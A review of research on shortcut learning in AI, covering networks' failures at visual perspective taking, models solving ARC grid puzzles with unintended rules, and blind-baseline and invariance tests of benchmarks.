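The three styles that remained difficult after meta-learning are the ones in which different shapes share most of their parts. A network that still compared shapes only roughly would do poorly on these styles, but the pairs may also just be harder to tell apart. Counting how often the network labels such pairs "same", and testing people on the same images, would help distinguish these explanations.

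## Seeing from another viewpoint: networks that reach human accuracy and then fail

*Visual perspective taking* means working out what is visible from somewhere else in a scene. It requires a sense of depth, unlike comparing two outlines on a plain background, and children develop it over their first decade. Linsley, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested this ability in *Visual perspective taking in humans and machines*, using a benchmark called the *3D perception challenge*. After fine-tuning, a few networks matched people on the viewpoint questions, but they fell far behind when the researchers moved the objects step by step past an obstacle. Nearly all the networks beat people on a simpler question about depth, but the researchers did not run a similar test on that result.

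### One set of images, two questions

Linsley and colleagues made the images from videos of single everyday objects in real surroundings. They turned each video into a 3D model by *Gaussian splatting*, which fills a virtual space with soft coloured blobs and adjusts them until they reproduce the video's frames. They then loaded the model into Unity, a game engine, added a green camera and a red ball, and rendered new images from positions near the path along which the video was filmed.

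Since the positions of both objects are known exactly, a program can compute the answers to two questions about each image. The *depth-order* question is whether the green camera or the red ball is nearer to the viewer. The *viewpoint* question is whether the green camera can see the ball. Zhou, Linsley and colleagues describe an earlier version of the benchmark in *Walk a mile in my shoes!* (2024) and point out that this design keeps the visual statistics constant across the two questions. If a network does well on one question and badly on the other, cluttered or unrealistic pictures can't explain the difference.

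Write v for the viewer's position, c for the green camera's and b for the ball's. The green camera is the nearer object if

‖c − v‖ < ‖b − v‖.

It can see the ball if it points towards the ball and no solid object contains any point of the straight line between them,

c + t(b − c), for 0 < t < 1.

This *line-of-sight* rule does not involve v. Walking around the scene can change which object is nearer, but it never changes whether the green camera can see the ball.

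For each scene, the researchers made five arrangements where the green camera could see the ball and five where it could not, and rendered 50 views of each. They discarded views where the camera or the ball was hidden and, for the depth-order task, also those where the two were about equally far away. The 7,480 training images for the viewpoint task came from 20 scenes, so they contain at most 200 different arrangements. The 94 test images came from ten other scenes.

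| Task | Training images | Test images | People tested | Human accuracy | Networks after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth order | 4,787 | 94 | 10 | 74.7% | 97% of networks beat people |
| Viewpoint | 7,480 | 94 | 20 | 86.8% | four networks reached human accuracy |
| Viewpoint, objects moved past an obstacle | none | 100 | 3 | 87% | best network scored 66% |

### Before and after fine-tuning

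Linsley and colleagues tested 327 models, 317 of them from a public library of image networks. At first they left these networks unchanged and trained only a *linear probe*, which computes an answer as a weighted sum of a network's internal features. A probe's accuracy indicates how much of the relevant information can easily be read from those features. Nearly all the networks approached or exceeded human accuracy on depth order, but most were near chance on viewpoint. In the earlier version, Zhou and colleagues found that the best network scored 66% on viewpoint without fine-tuning, compared with 86% for people.

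The researchers also tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and an early version of Gemini, giving each 20 example images with the right answers before every test image. These models did badly on the viewpoint task too. Even when the examples included written reasoning about which objects might block the view, accuracy was still at chance.

Fine-tuning changed the networks themselves over 30 passes through the training images. Afterwards, 97% of them beat people on depth order, and four reached human accuracy on viewpoint. The abstract describes people as "nearly perfect" on viewpoint, which overstates their 86.8% accuracy.

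With only 94 test images, luck could account for some of those four results. A network with a long-run accuracy of 80% has about a 5% chance of answering at least 82 of the 94 correctly, just above the human average. Among 300 such networks, about 15 would match people by luck. The four may be somewhat worse than people, although they had clearly learned something that worked in new scenes.

### Moving the objects past an obstacle

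For the third task, *VPT-Strategy*, Linsley and colleagues took ten more scenes and kept the viewer in one place. In each scene, they moved the green camera and the ball across the picture through ten positions, keeping the angle between them the same. The camera's view of the ball is clear at first, then something in the scene blocks it, and then it is clear again. The question is the same as before, so this is a controlled distribution shift. The networks received no further training.

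Suppose the view is clear at positions 1 to 3 and 8 to 10 and blocked at 4 to 7. Someone who follows the line of sight changes their answer twice and gets all ten right. A network that uses only the direction from the green camera to the ball gives the same answer every time, because the direction never changes. If that answer is "yes", the network scores 60%.

People scored 87%, almost the same as on the original viewpoint task. The best network, a Swin Transformer pretrained on a large version of ImageNet, scored 66%, so the four networks that had matched people must have lost about 20 points or more.

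Only three people took this task, too few to show how much individuals differ, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Its direction is fairly certain, because the 20 people who did the original task averaged 86.8%, and people in general would have to do about 20 points worse on the new images for the ranking to change.

According to the abstract, the networks "dropped back to chance", which is a looser claim than the results, where the best network scored 66%. A single network guessing on 100 evenly balanced images would score 66% or more only about once in a thousand tries. But 66% is the best of many results, and if 300 networks all guessed independently, there would be roughly a one-in-four chance that at least one scored that high. If the images were not evenly balanced, as in the invented example, a network could also beat 50% by always giving the more common answer. So the 66% is only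 weak evidence that the best network kept some of the skill, and "chance" may be a fair description of most of the others.

### Line of sight, or size and position?

Linsley and colleagues conclude that the networks did not learn to estimate the line of sight and relied instead on properties such as the size and position of the objects. The evidence for the first conclusion is stronger. A network that had learned the general rule should still succeed when the objects move, since the rule applies anywhere in the scene. The original test also used new scenes, so unfamiliar scenes alone can't explain the failure, and the human scores suggest that the images were not much harder.

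To find out what the networks used, the researchers made *attribution maps*, which show the pixels that most affect a network's decision. They measured how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly, and smoothed the result by averaging over noisy copies of the image. They then compared the highlighted area A with the area B covered by the green camera and the ball, using the *Dice coefficient*

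D = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|),

which is 0 if the areas don't overlap and 1 if they are identical. If a map highlights 300 pixels, the objects cover 200, and 100 pixels are in both areas, then D = 200/500 = 0.4.

The more accurate a network was on the original viewpoint task, the more its map overlapped with the green camera and the ball. That makes it less likely that the successful networks relied on a cue in the background. But the overlap doesn't distinguish following the line of sight from using a rule based on the two objects' size and position, since both require finding them. The overlap measure leaves out the object that could block the view, which would be more informative because it matters for the line of sight but not for the rule.

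Linsley and colleagues acknowledge that they could not determine exactly how the networks used the objects. Park and colleagues identified the shortcut in their texture experiments because the wrong answers followed the planted cue. Linsley and colleagues could check where in each series a network changes its answer. If the network relies on position, it should switch at about the same place on the screen in every scene, wherever the obstacle is.

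The training data may partly explain the failure, since many rules could fit 200 arrangements. The experiments with same-or-different shapes showed that the choice of examples and training method can determine whether a network transfers. Training on many more arrangements, including ones where a small movement changes the answer, might produce a network that follows the line of sight, so the failure does not show that these architectures cannot learn to do so.

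In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) compared the parts of ordinary photographs that networks use to recognise objects with the parts that people marked as important. The most accurate networks matched people's choices less closely than some weaker ones did. This makes it plausible that accurate networks use different information from people, though a different strategy is not necessarily a shortcut.

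### Which object is nearer?

The networks beat people most clearly on depth order, the task without a shift test. The human average there, 74.7%, comes from only ten people and is lower than the human average on viewpoint, so it was easier to beat.

The researchers did compare the mistakes that people and networks made, using *Cohen's kappa*,

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

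Agreement here is the share of images on which a person and a network are both right or both wrong. If a person gets 75% right and a network 90%, and their mistakes are unrelated, they should agree on 0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 70% of images. If they actually agree on 79%, κ is 0.3.

After fine-tuning, nearly all the networks made mistakes similar to people's on depth order, but only a handful did on viewpoint. This is some evidence that people and networks find the same depth images difficult. They could still be using different cues, because nearly any method will struggle when two objects are at almost the same distance.

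A simple rule about size could be enough for this task. An object of width W at distance d has a width of roughly fW/d in the picture, where f depends on the lens. The ball is therefore nearer whenever

(ball's width in the picture) / (green camera's width in the picture) > W_ball / W_camera.

If the generator always inserts a ball and a camera of the same actual sizes, the right-hand side is a constant, which a network could learn from thousands of labelled images. People had far less practice and would have to estimate the constant. The rule would stop working if the researchers changed the size of the ball.

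It is unknown whether the networks used this rule. Linsley and colleagues mention relative size as a likely cue, along with lighting, shadows and one object partly covering another, but they could not tell which cues either people or networks relied on. Randomly varying the ball's actual size would test the size rule directly.

Liu, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2026), in *Disentangling Pictorial Cue Understanding from Language Bias in VLMs*, list the 3D perception challenge among the benchmarks that contain several uncontrolled depth cues. They built a dataset that separates the cues. Each scene contains five objects of the same kind, one of which differs in size and is nearer or farther away than the rest. From a certain position, the difference in size cancels the difference in distance, so all five seem equally far away. They then add one or two cues, for example by raising the camera or letting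 near objects cast shadows on far ones.

Depth Anything V2, a network trained to estimate depth, was right on 51.8% of images with no cue, 65.4% with one and 74.5% with two. With one or two cues, it scored 70.9% on simulated images and 96.6% on real photographs. It scored slightly lower, 93.8%, on real photographs with an uncontrolled mixture of cues, so its high score there doesn't show that it needed many cues.

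Twelve vision language models, including GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, scored between 47% and 56%, and none did significantly better than chance. Their answers depended more on the wording of the question than on the cues in the image, so their scores may partly reflect trouble with the question format. Liu and colleagues did not test the networks that Linsley and colleagues fine-tuned, which may have learned to handle some of these cues.

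### Newer models

The models in the 3D perception challenge date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones do not seem to have been tested on it. Linsley and colleagues' project page lists no later results. The benchmark tests only *Level 1* perspective taking, which is judging what someone else can see. Zhou and Kong (2026), in *Beyond the Cartesian Illusion*, cite it as evidence that networks fail at both Level 1 and *Level 2*, which is judging how it looks to that person. Their own experiments use a different task.

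Newer models have had mixed results on other images. In *Beyond Recognition* (2025), models described scenes well but did worse when they had to take another viewpoint. *VB* (2026) includes 21 questions that involve several observers or what one observer knows about another's view. GPT-4o answered 95% of them correctly, GPT-5 86%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 81% and Claude Opus 4.5 67%. With so few questions, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-4o runs from about 77% to 99%, so these scores are weak evidence for ranking the models.

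Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models*, provide better evidence about what models do when they fail. Their Level 2 task shows a string of characters and asks how it looks to someone on the opposite side, which requires rotating it 180 degrees. Most of the 103 models they tested scored below chance. About three quarters of the errors repeated the string as shown, which let the researchers identify the wrong rule the models were following. The models did better on mental rotation and reasoning about another person when tested on each separately, and failed mainly when they had to combine the two.

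Linsley and colleagues suggest that training on static images may be a poor way to learn about 3D scenes. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa, 2026) tested VGGT, a network that learns from several views of the same scene by predicting depth and camera positions. The task was to pick, from three images, the one showing a different object. On a scale where 0% is guessing and 100% is perfect, VGGT scored 83.0% and people 78.9%, a difference that was not statistically significant. DINOv2, which provides VGGT's initial image features, scored 28.5%.

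VGGT had no training on this task, so unlike the fine-tuned networks, it could not have learned a cue from the task's labelled examples. Bonnen and colleagues also found that people were more accurate on the images where the network was more confident. But the task requires recognising a shape from different angles, which a network could do well without being able to tell whether something blocks another observer's view.

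## ARC grid puzzles: right answers from unintended rules

The networks in the viewpoint experiments learned one task from thousands of labelled images. The puzzles in the *Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (ARC) allow less of that kind of practice, because each has its own rule and only a few examples of it. François Chollet, an AI researcher, published ARC in 2019 to test how well people and machines work out unfamiliar rules. AI models now outscore the average person on it. But when researchers read the rules that some models gave for their answers, they found that many relied on coincidences in the examples.

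### How the puzzles work

An ARC puzzle consists of grids with up to 30 rows and 30 columns, where each cell has one of ten colours. Two or more *demonstrations*, typically three, each show a grid before and after a change. The solver has to work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new test grid. An answer counts only if every cell is right.

Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) explain in *ARC Prize 2025* that the puzzles require no language or specialised facts. Solvers need only *core knowledge*, such as the ideas of an object, a hole or a small number, which children usually acquire before the age of four. The original puzzles are now called ARC-AGI-1. ARC-AGI-2 contains more complex puzzles in the same format, and ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games.

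An ARC puzzle can combine several ideas, which makes it hard to tell which ones a solver has understood. In 2023, Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell created ConceptARC, a set of simpler puzzles that each focus on one of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". Each concept has ten puzzles with three test grids each, for a total of 480.

### A narrow lead over people

*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested three *reasoning models*, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The models received each grid either as a picture or as rows of digits from 0 to 9, one for each colour. Nearly all tests of AI models on ARC use digits. In some runs, the models could also write and run Python code. The human participants, from the earlier ConceptARC study, saw pictures and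 built their answers in an editing tool. The table gives first-attempt accuracy in per cent.

| | Digits | Digits, with Python | Pictures | Pictures, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 77.1 | 75.6 | 5.6 | 29.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 66.0 | 60.4 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 60.2 | 55.0 | 5.2 | 6.9 |
| People | not tested | not tested | 73.0 | not tested |

With digits, o3 beat people by 4.1 points. That lead is barely larger than the sampling error on 480 test grids, which is nearly 4 points either way. Some of the models' errors were only in formatting. Claude's score would have risen from 60.2% to 72.5% if the researchers had accepted right answers in the wrong format.

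Whether o3 or people scored higher depended on the concept. o3 with Python did better than people on counting puzzles (80% to 61%) but worse on puzzles that involve cleaning up a noisy image (47% to 89%). Counting puzzles often need only a short row of cells as the answer, while the clean-up puzzles require the solver to reproduce most of a large grid.

### Removing the top and bottom objects

The researchers asked the models to state their rule along with each answer, then sorted the rules into three classes. An *intended* rule uses the concept the puzzle's designers had in mind. An *unintended* rule fits all the demonstrations but relies on something else. An *incorrect* rule does not fit the demonstrations.

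In one puzzle, each demonstration shows several coloured shapes, and the top and bottom ones disappear. One participant wrote that you "simply remove the top object and the bottom object only". Claude gave essentially the same rule. The rule from o3 was to remove all the smallest objects, which does not fit every demonstration.

Gemini gave an unintended rule with four steps:

1. Find all the connected shapes.
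2. Sort them by their number of cells, from smallest to largest.
3. If two shapes are the same size, put the one with the lower colour digit first.
4. Delete the first two shapes on the list.

This rule works on the demonstrations, so the top and bottom shapes must have come first on the list each time. It failed on the test grid, where Gemini's answer was wrong. That made the grid a conflict item for the rule, though nobody had designed it as one.

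The third step relies on the numerical order of the digits that stand for colours. Blue is 1 and green is 3, but a person who sees a blue shape and a green one has no reason to rank them. If the shapes were recoloured, the correct answer would still be to remove the top and bottom ones, but Gemini's rule might pick others.

An unintended rule can also give the right answer. Another puzzle asks for the colour in the middle of the input. Claude's rule was to find the digits that appear least often, sort them, and return the second smallest, or the only one if there is just one. In an invented example, the model receives a row of blue, yellow and orange cells as 1, 4, 7. Each digit appears once and the second smallest is 4, so the rule correctly returns yellow. If the first two cells swap places, the middle cell is blue, but the rule still returns yellow. Claude's answer on the real test grid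 was right, and it would have counted as a success under an ordinary accuracy score.

Other unintended rules did not depend on the digits. In a puzzle about overlapping shapes, Claude identified the bottom shape by finding the colour that filled the smallest fraction of its bounding box. In a puzzle about inside and outside, Gemini's rule was to erase any magenta cell that touches a black area connected to the grid's edge. Taken literally, this rule would erase the border of a solid three-by-three magenta square outside the container but leave its middle cell.

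However, not every unintended rule is a shortcut. For a task that required extracting one copy of a repeating pattern, o3 gave a rule that finds the shortest repeating unit in each row and then the shortest repeating block of rows. Few people would describe the task that way, but the rule might also work on new grids.

### How often the rule was unintended

The table shows the rules behind right answers, in per cent. The models received digits and could use Python.

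| | Intended | Unintended | Incorrect | Not classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72.7 | 20.9 | 6.3 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4 | 19.7 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.3 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 1.1 |
| People | 74.0 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 18.8 |

About 27% of o3's right answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's. o3 scored highest without Python, and its share in that setting was about 32%.

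The human figure is uncertain because 18.8% of the human rules were missing or too unclear to classify. If all of these were unintended or incorrect, the human share would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. If they resembled the other human rules, it would be about 9%. The second assumption seems more plausible, since a person who writes a vague description may still have the right idea.

If we count only the test grids where both the answer was right and the rule was the intended one, o3 with Python succeeded on 55%. People succeeded on between 54% and 68%, or about 66% if the unclassified rules resembled the others. On that assumption, o3 goes from leading people by 2.6 points to trailing them by more than 11.

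The percentages Beger and colleagues report also let readers calculate how often each kind of rule led o3 to the right answer.

| o3's rule | Test grids | Right answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 275 | 264 | 96% |
| Unintended | 137 | 76 | 55% |
| Incorrect | 65 | 23 | 35% |
| Not classified | 3 | 0 | 0% |

o3 almost always got the answer right when it stated the intended rule, but it failed nearly half the time when it stated an unintended one, even though that rule fitted every demonstration. The 76 right answers that came with unintended rules contributed about 16 points to its score, far more than its lead over people. We can't simply subtract those points, because o3 might have found the intended rule for some of those puzzles if the unintended one hadn't happened to fit the demonstrations.

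Unintended rules were also most common where models did badly. Of the models' rules that fitted the demonstrations, 71% were unintended for the overlapping-shapes concept and 52% for the cleaning-up concept. o3 scored below people on both. ConceptARC differs in this way from Colored MNIST, where the shortcut raised the score.

People had to state a rule only when their answer was right, so nobody knows how many of their wrong answers came from unintended rules. In another study, *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) searched for programs that would reproduce people's wrong answers on the original ARC puzzles. These programs tended to be shorter than a program for the correct rule, and the difference was larger than in a control that used correct answers. This indirect evidence suggests that people may often settle on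 a rule that is too simple, whereas some of the models' unintended rules were more complicated than the intended one.

### Are the stated rules the real ones?

A model could find its answer one way and then write down a different rule. Beger and colleagues checked whether each stated rule matched the model's answer. When the grids were given as digits, the two matched in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the model. If the answer is right, a match is only weak evidence that the model used the stated rule, because the intended and unintended rules produce the same grid. A match is stronger evidence when the answer is wrong, since few other rules would lead to exactly that error.

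The classification also involved judgement. One team member classified each rule and another reviewed it. When four annotators independently classified the same 192 rules, pairs of them agreed on 84.8% on average, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.70. Individual classifications are therefore open to dispute, but differences between annotators would have to favour people systematically to produce a gap as large as the one between 21% and 3%. Such a bias is possible, because the annotators do not appear to have been blinded to whether a rule came from a person or a model.

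The wording of the rules is consistent with this, since people more often used words such as "object", "shape" and "square", while the models more often used "cell", "row" and "value". The researchers chose these words by hand after reading the rules, and they call the result preliminary. The difference may also partly reflect the input, since people saw shapes and the models received numbers.

### Pictures: more understanding than the score suggests

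All three models were much less accurate with pictures, but they often stated the intended rule without giving the right answer. With Python, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the test grids and gave the right answer for only 29.2%. The figures were 23.5% and 5.8% for Gemini, and 14.4% and 6.9% for Claude. All three differences are statistically significant.

The models often got the grid size wrong or put an object slightly out of place. Such visual errors appeared in 49% of o3's answers and 77% of Gemini's. Python helped o3 by letting it read the grid with image-processing software. A model that infers the rule but miscounts the columns gets no credit, so accuracy understated how often the models inferred the rule.

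Poor vision does not explain the whole drop, however. With digits, o3 stated the intended rule for about 57% of the test grids. Switching from digits to pictures therefore reduced its accuracy by 46 points but its share of intended rules by only 17 points.

### A coincidence in three examples

The block-tower and closed-outline generators each built a regularity into thousands of images, and networks learned it during training. ConceptARC has no such shared cue. Its designers made the puzzles by hand, and each puzzle has its own accidental regularities. Two or three demonstrations are too few to rule out every unintended rule, so a model that searches through many possible rules may find one that fits by chance.

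The digits add another source of coincidences because, unlike the colours in a picture, they have an order and can be odd or even. In a puzzle about above and below, o3 based its rule on which colour had the larger digit, and this worked because the relevant colour had the larger one in both demonstrations. People never saw the digits, so they could not have used this rule. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people might take some of the same shortcuts if they had to solve the puzzles from digits, but nobody has tested this.

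o3 scored 77.1% and people scored 73.0%, but they received different information. When models and people both received pictures, people led by at least 44 points. That comparison also has a problem, because much of the models' difficulty came from reading the grid.

### Replacing the digits with symbols

If the digits are only an arbitrary code for colours, another code should work equally well. In a revised version of their study, Beger and colleagues tested this with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on the original ARC puzzles and ARC-AGI-2. They replaced each digit with a symbol, such as "?" for 1 and "@" for 3. This is an invariance test, because only the symbols in the correct answer change. The table gives accuracy in per cent for two runs.

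| | Digits | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, public evaluation set | 77.2 and 80.8 | 63.2 and 67.1 |
| ARC-AGI-2, public evaluation set | 22.5 and 23.5 | 16.8 and 13.5 |

Accuracy fell by an average of about 14 points on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 points on ARC-AGI-2. The researchers suggest that training on ARC puzzles made the model overfit to the usual digits, and that it may also have used numerical shortcuts.

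GPT-5.2 might have used the order of the digits, or it might just have had more practice with grids of digits than with grids of punctuation marks. These explanations are hard to separate, but shuffling which colour each digit stands for would help. The format would stay familiar, while a rule such as "pick the larger digit" would often give a different answer. The researchers describe their experiment as preliminary, and it covers only one model.

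Other evidence suggests that models have seen many ARC puzzles. When Chollet and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3, their instructions mentioned neither ARC nor its colours. The model still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning, matching ARC's standard colour code. They conclude that ARC data were well represented in its training, but can't tell whether the developers intended this or how much it raised the model's score. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduces the newest version of the benchmark, adds that training on enough similar puzzles could remove much of the need to work out new rules during the test.

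### Ten test grids instead of three

A model that has found only a partial rule may get one test grid right by luck, but it is less likely to get ten right. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) built a generator that can produce many test grids for each puzzle. It combines a layout that determines the objects in the grid, a selector that picks some of them, and an action that changes them. For example, it might draw a rectangle surrounded by small markers, select the objects inside the rectangle and turn them green.

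The researchers used this generator to make 100 new puzzles for each of the 16 concepts, each with three demonstrations and ten test grids. They checked all 1,600 puzzles by hand and corrected the 6.2% that were inconsistent or ambiguous. They then tested eight reasoning models whose weights are publicly available, again using digits.

The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.5% of the test grids, compared with 86.7% on the original ConceptARC. It solved at least one of the ten grids for 93% of the puzzles but all ten for only 23%. For 69% of the puzzles, at least one model solved all ten grids, so most of the failures cannot be due to impossible test grids.

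Careless slips can't fully explain this pattern. If a model got 5% of the grids wrong when it knew a puzzle's rule and all of them wrong when it didn't, an overall score of 63.5% would mean solving at least one grid in about 67% of the puzzles and all ten in about 40%. Qwen's actual figures were 93% and 23%, so it must have solved some grids in many puzzles without reliably applying the full rule.

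Qwen may have found the intended rule on some attempts and a different one on others, rather than using one faulty rule throughout. The researchers posed each test grid as a separate question, so the model had to work out the rule again each time. When Beger and colleagues ran each of their three models three times on 48 test grids, a model's rule fell into the same class all three times in only about 55% of cases.

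The drop from 86.7% to 63.5% has more than one possible cause. Models may have trained on the original puzzles, which have been public since 2023, and Mondorf and colleagues judge the new ones to be no harder. But the new puzzles also differ in form. Qwen's accuracy on counting fell from 91% to 33%, perhaps because the new puzzles show the count as coloured stripes over the original grid instead of as a separate bar. Nobody has tested people on the new puzzles, and the researchers did not classify the models' rules, so the drop alone can't establish that models used shortcuts on the original ones.

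A further experiment suggests how much the number of demonstrations matters. The researchers trained VARC, a small vision transformer, only on the demonstrations for these puzzles. With three per puzzle, it solved 17.6% of the test grids and got all ten right for 2% of the puzzles. With 24 per puzzle, it solved 77.4% and got all ten right for 58.3%, better than any of the much larger models, which were given only three. More demonstrations rule out more partial rules but also provide more training, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

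Mondorf and colleagues also looked at how Qwen represents the puzzles internally. They measured how often two puzzles that share a property produce more similar internal activity than two that do not, where chance is 50%. In the layer that grouped puzzles by action most strongly, the figure was 73.4% for puzzles with the same action, such as recolouring or moving objects, and 64.5% for puzzles with the same ConceptARC concept. The model evidently represents something more abstract than individual cells, though not mainly the concepts the designers used to organise the benchmark. The researchers did not test whether the model uses these representations to solve the puzzles.

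### Five uses of the same rule

Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, took a different approach with newer models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Someone who understands a puzzle's rule should be able to do more with it than fill in one grid. After showing a model the demonstrations, they tested whether it could:

- write a program that carries out the rule
- judge which of five new examples follow it
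- make up a new example
- repair a faulty one
- work backwards from a final grid to a possible starting grid

On 400 puzzles from the ARC-AGI-1 training set, the five models scored between 63% and 89% with ordinary scoring, but passed all five tests on only 21% to 58% of the puzzles. On 50 new puzzles, they passed all five on 1% to 8%.

Some of this drop is expected, because a model that passed each of the five tests 90% of the time, independently of the others, would pass all five only 59% of the time. The models' inconsistency is more informative. When a model wrote a correct program for an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle but failed to classify an example, make one up or work backwards, its wrong answer agreed with its own program only 21% of the time. So even a model that can state the intended rule does not always use it.

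This inconsistency is not evidence of a shortcut, because the wrong answers may not follow any fixed rule. The models also ran mostly at low reasoning effort, and no formal study has measured how often people pass all five tests.

### Current scores

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scores 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 in the November 2026 results listed by ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 score within two points of it on both. The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) gives the average individual's accuracy as 76% on ARC-AGI-1 and 60% on ARC-AGI-2.

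Memorised answers can't explain all the recent progress. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner of the foundation's latest competition scored 91.25% on a private set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, up from 24.03% for the previous year's winner. But private puzzles can resemble public ones, so a system may benefit from practice on similar rules.

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the demonstrations with games that have no instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by trial and error. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on it, but only with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, as Faisal notes. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the earlier GPT-6 Astra's best score was 99.9% with the adapted setup and 62.7% with the standard one. In the standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning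 between requests and condenses long conversations.

No study appears to have classified the rules behind these newest scores as Beger and colleagues did for o3. The closest is ARC Prize's analysis of GPT-6 Astra, which looked at the notes the model wrote while playing. The notes used a compact notation to record the positions of objects, how the controls worked and the planned sequence of moves. With the adapted setup, the model also needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. That would be difficult if it had badly misunderstood the rules, because wrong predictions waste moves. A player can also notice and correct a mistaken rule during a game, but has no such chance in a puzzle with three fixed demonstrations. But the published notes are selected examples, and ARC Prize did not systematically compare them with the rules that the games' designers intended or that people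 inferred.

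## Tests that expose a shortcut, and what each can show

With the ARC puzzles, researchers could ask a model to write down its rule. Most vision networks give only an answer, so researchers have to infer the rule from what happens when they change the model or the task. The table lists the main ways to do this.

| Test | What the researcher does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding input | Hides something that the intended rule needs | CLEVR questions without the images |
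| Blind training | Trains a model without images on part of the test set | VSI-Bench |
| Simple baseline | Tries a program too crude to have the intended skill | Counting black pixels in SVRT images |
| Invariance | Changes something that leaves the answer the same | Symbols instead of digits in ARC grids |
| Reversing a cue | Makes the cue point to the wrong answer | Block towers where local and global stability disagree |
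| Holding out combinations | Tests familiar parts in new combinations | CLEVR's CoGenT, with the colours of cubes and cylinders swapped |

Withholding input, blind training and simple baselines show how high a model can score without the intended skill. They reveal weaknesses in a benchmark, but a model that scored well on it may still have the skill. Invariance tests, reversed cues and held-out combinations examine the model itself, but its accuracy can drop for reasons other than a shortcut.

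### Withholding part of the input

In *SYNCR*, Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of questions that each require two to four simulated videos. They then asked the same questions with all the videos, with one chosen at random, and with none. The table gives the percentage accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on six of the eight tasks.

| Task | All videos | One video | No video | Guessing |
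|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put shuffled clips in order | 100 | 24 | 24 | 25 |
| Find the time difference between cameras | 88 | 12 | 28 | 25 |
| Find the same object in another video | 88 | 28 | 20 | 25 |
| Compare numbers of collisions | 60 | 4 | 20 | 20 |
| Plan a route through a building | 60 | 28 | 24 | 25 |
| Find the fastest object | 20 | 8 | 16 | 25 |

On the first five tasks, the model clearly needed more than the wording and more than a single video. The test is uninformative for the fastest-object task, because the model did no better than guessing even with all the videos.

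A blind score also depends on what the blind model has learned. Ghazanfari and colleagues fine-tuned an open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on 15,960 questions from the same generators, which raised its average accuracy from 32.6% to 61.6%. Without the videos, the fine-tuned model was near chance on seven tasks but scored 39.5% on route planning. The wording of the route questions must therefore contain a useful pattern, although no model had exceeded chance on them without videos before fine-tuning.

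With videos, the fine-tuned model identified the fastest object 75% of the time, compared with 68% for the majority vote of four graduate students. The model answered 200 questions and the students 100, so the 7-point lead is within sampling error. The wording of the questions can't explain the model's score, because without videos the model scored near chance on this task. But this blind test can't reveal a cue in the videos, because it removes them.

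A high blind score also needs interpretation. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o correctly answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions in MMMU, a benchmark of specialist questions about images, without seeing the images. A model might do this with facts it already knows, such as how tall refrigerators usually are, or with a pattern in the benchmark's answers. For example, in VSI-Bench, which asks about videos of indoor scenes, the answer to more than half of the counting questions is "2".

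### Training a blind model on the test set

An untrained model can't know that "2" is such a common answer in VSI-Bench. Brown and colleagues therefore let a blind model learn from the benchmark, using a procedure called *cross-validation*:

1. Divide the questions at random into five groups.
2. Fine-tune Qwen2-7B, a language model that takes only text, on the questions and answers in four of the groups.
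3. Test it on the fifth group.
4. Start again from the original model and repeat until each group has served as the test once.

Each question x then has a score s(x) from a model that did not train on it. For a multiple-choice question, s(x) is the probability that the model gives to the right option. For a numerical question, it measures how close the model's answer is. If s₀(x) is the score of the same model before fine-tuning and there are N questions, the average gain is

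gain = (1/N) Σ [s(x) − s₀(x)].

Subtracting s₀(x) separates what the model learned on the benchmark from what it had learned before. The table gives average scores in per cent and gains in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 |
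| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

The two largest gains are on benchmarks whose questions come from templates. Many CV-Bench questions, for example, are about which of two objects is closer. Books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 such questions that mention them, and a bookcase is the closer object in none of the 42 that mention one.

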